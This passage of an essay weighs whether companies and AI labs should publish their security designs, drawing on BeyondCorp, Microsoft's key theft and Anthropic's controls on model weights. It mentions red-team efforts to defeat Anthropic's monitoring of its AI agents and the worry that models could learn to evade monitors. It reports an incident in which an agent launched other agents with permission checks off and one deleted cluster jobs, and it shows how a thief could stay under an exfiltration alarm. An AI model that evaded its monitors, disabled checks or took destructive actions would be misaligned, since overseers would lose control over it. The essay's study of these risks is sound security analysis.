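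The group learned about Microsoft's systems despite the company's secrecy. It had broken into Microsoft's network in 2021 and read internal documents, apparently looking for information about logins and how cloud services were managed. Microsoft suspected that the group had found the flaw in the email service by trial and error.

The board also said the Aurora attackers had wanted to know where companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers worked on it, and how the companies managed their keys. Attackers therefore do value information about security, especially details that lead them to a particular person or system. The BeyondCorp papers omitted most such details, but they printed their authors' names and email addresses.

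Microsoft might have benefited from publishing more about its key management, since outsiders could have criticised the manual process. But it already used a better method for business accounts. The board blamed a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority, which publication might have exposed but could not have fixed by itself.

Outsiders did contribute once Microsoft disclosed the theft. The security company Wiz concluded that the key could have given access to many more types of application than Microsoft had first reported. The board also criticised cloud companies for sometimes not publishing flaws that they can fix without customers having to act, and recommended that they publish all of them through the CVE system.

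### Why a lack of known attacks proves little

The three published designs had different results:

| | BeyondCorp | Private Cloud Compute | SGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did publication help outsiders find flaws? | No public example | Yes, at least one | Yes, many |
| Did a known real attack use the details? | No | No | None well documented |
| Did others adopt the design? | Yes | Similar services exist | Developers built software for it |
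| Did the company revise it? | Yes, from its own experience | Presumably, after Sentry's report | Yes, after researchers' attacks |

Outsiders found flaws in the two systems they could run and test, but not in the one they could only read about. This suggests that a written description attracts less useful scrutiny than a working copy, though it may also help attackers less.

The absence of known attacks is weak evidence that publication is safe. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of a serious attack each year, and publishing its design doubles this to 4%. The chance of no attack in the 12 years since the first BeyondCorp paper would be 78% without publication and 61% with it. If only half of all attacks become public, the chance of hearing about no attack rises to 89% without publication and 78% with it. An observer would probably hear of no attacks even if publication had doubled the risk.

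Even when an attack is known, investigators may not be able to tell whether the attackers used a published design. They can sometimes recover an intruder's software or commands, but not a list of everything the intruder had read. Microsoft could not even establish how its key had left its systems.

Companies that publish may also have better security to begin with. Google published its first BeyondCorp paper almost five years after Aurora, when it had a new design to present. Apple could publish a system it had designed for outside inspection. A company that still changed important keys by hand would have more reason to keep its design private.

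Publishing security designs could appear to reduce breaches even if it had no effect, because companies with strong security may be more likely to publish. For example, suppose that 50 of 100 companies have strong security and a 10% chance of a breach over five years, while the other 50 have weak security and a 30% chance. If 20 strong companies and five weak ones publish their designs, the average risk is 14% among those that publish and 22% among the rest.

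The board's recommendations would reduce this problem for cloud companies that serve the US government. The board wanted CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to check each year which security practices the major ones followed and publish the results. CISA would also name any company that refused to provide the information, so companies with weak security could not avoid the comparison by staying silent.

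## What the evidence implies for AI labs that publish their security designs

An AI lab's most valuable secret is usually a set of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them and has enough computers can run the model without the lab's monitoring or restrictions. Like Google's BeyondCorp papers, a lab's description of how it protects its weights gives outsiders nothing they can run. Nobody appears to have measured how such descriptions affect a lab's security, so conclusions about them are inferences from other companies and other kinds of disclosure.

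### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has described its security in several documents since 2024. These documents show how much one lab was willing to reveal, though other labs may have chosen differently.

In October 2024, the policy page that Anthropic has maintained since 2023 listed 17 types of planned security controls, including fake model weights to bait intruders and searches of its offices for listening devices. The company kept the list general because it wanted to be open without helping attackers.

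In May 2025, Anthropic published a report on ASL-3, the protections it applies to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. According to the report, an employee who needs a model's weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Company computers block software that Anthropic has not approved.

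A more unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic published this idea without giving the actual limit. Suppose that a model's weights take up one terabyte and an alarm sounds if more than five megabytes leave per second. A thief who knows the exact limit can stay just below it and copy everything in a little over two days. A thief who knows only that a limit exists might copy one megabyte per second, which takes almost 12 days, or try ten megabytes per second and set off the alarm.

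The report also says that ASL-3 is not meant to stop some attackers, including governments that target Anthropic specifically and "sophisticated insiders". The latter term covers any employee who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic had broadened the insider exclusion on 14 May 2025. Before that, its policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Outsiders could see the change because the company publishes a record of its policy revisions.

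The February 2026 Risk Report from Anthropic lists ten controls on model weights and withholds some information about the two-person rule. The August edition withholds caveats on six of the ten without identifying them, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The August edition also leaves out specific weaknesses in the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents, to keep them out of search engines and training data. A future model could learn from a published document how to avoid its monitors, which is a reason for secrecy that ordinary software companies rarely have.

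These documents list many types of control but give few settings. One exception is the requirement that employees with privileged access to cloud systems log in again every hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and that the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

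### Whether readers can improve a written design

Scrutiny improves software when outsiders can examine the actual system, have the skill and a reason to do so, and can report flaws safely to someone who will fix them. A published security design meets few of these conditions by itself.

Readers can still look for gaps in the reasoning. For example, ASL-3 is supposed to stop corporate espionage, but Anthropic also offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop their own AI models. A reader can therefore ask whether ASL-3 protects the weights from cloud employees with physical access to the machines. Anthropic says its partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, but readers can't check whether they do.

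Someone with access to the working system can find much more than someone who only reads its published design. In February and March 2026, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. ai.rud.is reports that the employee found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. One skilled person with access may help a lab more than thousands of readers. This would fit the studies of code review, in which relevant experience mattered more than the number of reviewers.

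Labs may also come to depend less on outsiders for some kinds of testing. Anthropic compared an automated testing system with human participants in bug bounties for its biological weapons filters. The system matched or beat the best human entry on all eight questions for each of three generations of filters. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. These tests concerned a model's answers, so the result may not apply to break-ins at a company.

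Outsiders usually need permission to test a company's network, because breaking in without it is a crime. Bug bounties give this permission and a channel for reports, but they don't ensure that anyone else learns from the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub paid rewards for flaws in AI agent tools but issued no CVE numbers or public warnings for them. Users of older versions may not know they are exposed. When the flaw is in a lab's internal systems, only that lab has to fix it, but other labs may have made the same mistake.

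Attackers can use a published design as soon as it appears, even if no defender responds to it. Anderson's result does not apply here, because a written design helps attackers plan faster but gives outside defenders little to test. The benefits of publishing would have to come mainly from other labs copying good ideas, or from public pressure on the lab to keep its promises.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

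In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that they got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral, founded a few months earlier by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, was working under a programme that allows outsiders to test Anthropic's systems.

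According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents exploited flaws in commercial software that many companies use for tasks such as administration and sales. They gained access to meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models. Cathedral argued that weaknesses in ordinary office software could endanger even the most advanced organisations.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contact details and basic account records. The company said that Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its AI systems' code or their weights. Its spokesperson told the *Washington Post* that Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup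 Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

The two companies also disagreed about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the risk to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Cathedral sells security tools to governments and companies, so it had a commercial reason to make the intrusion sound serious. Anthropic had an obvious reason to play it down.

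One independent expert who saw the draft, Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports him as saying that outside applications connected to company systems are a common and difficult risk, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

None of these accounts mentions a published security design. Anthropic said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into its own software before it tried the commercial tools. If so, Cathedral probably had no document that directly identified the weak point. Its 12-hour figure may cover only the method that worked.

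Anthropic's May 2025 report had listed third-party services as a possible route for stealing data, but attackers hardly needed the report to think of this, because nearly every company uses such services. An employee who resigned in September 2026 had publicly criticised Anthropic's reliance on conventional commercial software. The published designs concentrate on the weights, which might suggest to an attacker that business systems are less well protected, though there is no evidence that Cathedral reasoned this way. Chowdhary (2026) notes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that nobody has named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders cannot trace the route in detail.

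The intrusion is also weak evidence that the published controls on the weights work. Cathedral did not reach the weights, but the public accounts do not describe how hard it tried.

### What a lab could disclose

A lab can publish some information about its security and withhold the rest. The table gives a separate judgement for each of five kinds of information, inferred from the closest cases in ordinary software and company security.

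| Information | Closest evidence | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, including which attackers the lab plans for | Kerckhoffs's rule, BeyondCorp | Publish | Moderate |
| Architecture | Private Cloud Compute, SGX | Publish, preferably with something to test | Moderate |
| Exact configuration | The theft of Microsoft's signing key | Keep secret | Moderate |
| Suppliers | Cathedral, Drift | Keep most names secret | Weak |
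| Unfixed weaknesses | F5, PHP2Shell | Keep secret until repaired | Strong |

A good security principle still works when attackers know it. A thief who learns that two people must approve access to the model weights still has to deceive or recruit both of them. If a lab says which attackers it does not expect to stop, it may encourage some of them, but a government capable of stealing weights would probably try anyway. Customers and regulators learn more from this admission than from a general promise of strong security.

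Outsiders found flaws in Apple's and Intel's designs because they had working systems to attack. A lab could offer something similar by building a copy of its access controls, putting worthless files in place of the weights, and inviting people to steal those files. Anthropic has already built prototypes of highly isolated environments to see how much they would slow its work. Opening such a prototype to outside testers would give them more to examine than a diagram, although it would not show whether the lab had set up its real systems the same way.

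**Exact configuration** includes the data limit that triggers an alarm, the names of people who approve access and the list of systems with exceptions. The group that stole Microsoft's key had apparently looked for similar details beforehand. Outside reviewers would gain little from seeing a lab's settings, especially since they change often. The lab would also have to keep the public copy up to date, or reviewers would waste time on settings it no longer used.

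If a lab publishes a list of the software it uses, outsiders can warn it about new flaws, but attackers can use the list too. Attackers can often identify suppliers from login pages or job advertisements, so keeping the list secret may not protect much. Some attackers work for a supplier and don't need the list. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key, which they used to run models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks. Nobody took the weights, and Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip in April 2026.

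The F5 and PHP2Shell cases suggest that learning of a flaw before it is fixed saves attackers much of the work of finding it. Outsiders cannot repair a lab's network, so publishing a weakness there helps attackers without helping the lab fix it. A lab can still admit the general problem. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its monitoring does not cover all its AI agents but withheld the specific ways to disable the monitoring.

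### The argument for publishing more

Published commitments let outsiders see when a company changes or misses them. Anthropic calls its public safety roadmap a "forcing function" that helps departments work together. In May 2026, the company postponed the first phase of its research into isolated environments from 15 May to 30 September, and wrote that it doubted isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. In October, it judged that it had broadly met the goal but added that it had not focused on matching physical security, a reservation outsiders would have missed if they had seen only the word "completed".

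Labs can also learn from one another. When it announced ASL-3, Anthropic said many of its more than 100 controls followed the practices of other security-conscious organisations. If those organisations had kept everything secret, Anthropic would have had to work out more of these controls alone.

Accounts of failures may help other labs more than descriptions of controls do. The August Risk Report describes an incident in which old instructions caused an AI agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic noticed only because of the deletions, since its monitoring covered none of the agents involved. Another lab can search its own instructions for the same mistake, and an attacker learns little once Anthropic has blocked it.

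The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. That approval depended on Anthropic not having left out the worst incidents. While disclosure is voluntary, readers cannot rule out such omissions, and a frank lab may look less secure than a silent one. A legal requirement to disclose would reduce that disadvantage. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that developers publish a safety framework and, at least every six months, a risk report.

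### The argument for secrecy against states

Secrecy matters most against governments, because they have the time and staff to exploit small details. Anthropic said in its August report that no leading AI developer could yet stop sophisticated state attackers, according to ai.rud.is. A lab in that position can't claim, as the designer of a good cipher can, that its defences will hold even after it publishes them.

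A lab is also more like the army in Swire's model than like a software maker, because it can order its own staff to make a repair. Theft of model weights may be permanent, since a lab can replace a stolen key but cannot make stolen weights stop working.

Some defences work only if attackers don't know the details. Anthropic has said publicly that it planned to use fake weights as bait. Announcing this may help, since a thief has to wonder whether the stolen files are real. But publishing where the fakes are would make them useless. The limit on outgoing data also works better if attackers have to guess it.

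A government can learn about a lab without reading its publications, by recruiting employees, breaking into a supplier or recording conversations. In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in a room used by executives. Public accounts do not establish that any government was involved, but the case shows how a lab's plans could leak. Anthropic gives the full version of its roadmap to every full-time employee, so one disloyal person could pass it on. Secrecy can slow a state down, but a lab should still design its defences as if the state had the documents.

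### Confidential review

A lab can let a few outsiders examine what it won't publish. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the text it had removed from the public version and asked whether removing it was appropriate. It promised to show some outside reviewers the text removed from its February 2026 report on sabotage by its models and ask them the same question. This helps because readers of the public version can't tell whether a company removed a passage to stop attackers or to avoid embarrassment.

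The choice of reviewer matters too, since a lab could pick a friendly one. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outside evaluators usually have, and set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such work.

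Microsoft similarly lets approved governments inspect the source code of Windows and other products under controlled conditions, so they can look for backdoors without the code becoming public. But a government that finds a flaw may prefer to exploit it, as Anderson reported of US agencies. A lab that invites a government to review its defences takes the same risk. A non-profit reviewer is less likely to have a use for the flaw, but may be easier for spies to break into.

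Confidential review also loses some of the benefit of having many reviewers. In bug bounties, newcomers often found flaws that earlier searchers had missed, while a lab may work with the same few reviewers for years. Reviewers can also miss flaws, as the laboratory that certified Juniper's ScreenOS did. Changing reviewers regularly would help with both problems, but more people would learn the lab's secrets.

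The public still has to decide how much to trust a review it cannot read. Without showing attackers where to look, a reviewer could publish what it examined, how many days it spent, how many serious weaknesses it found and how many of them the lab repaired within 90 days, the deadline Project Zero gives software makers.
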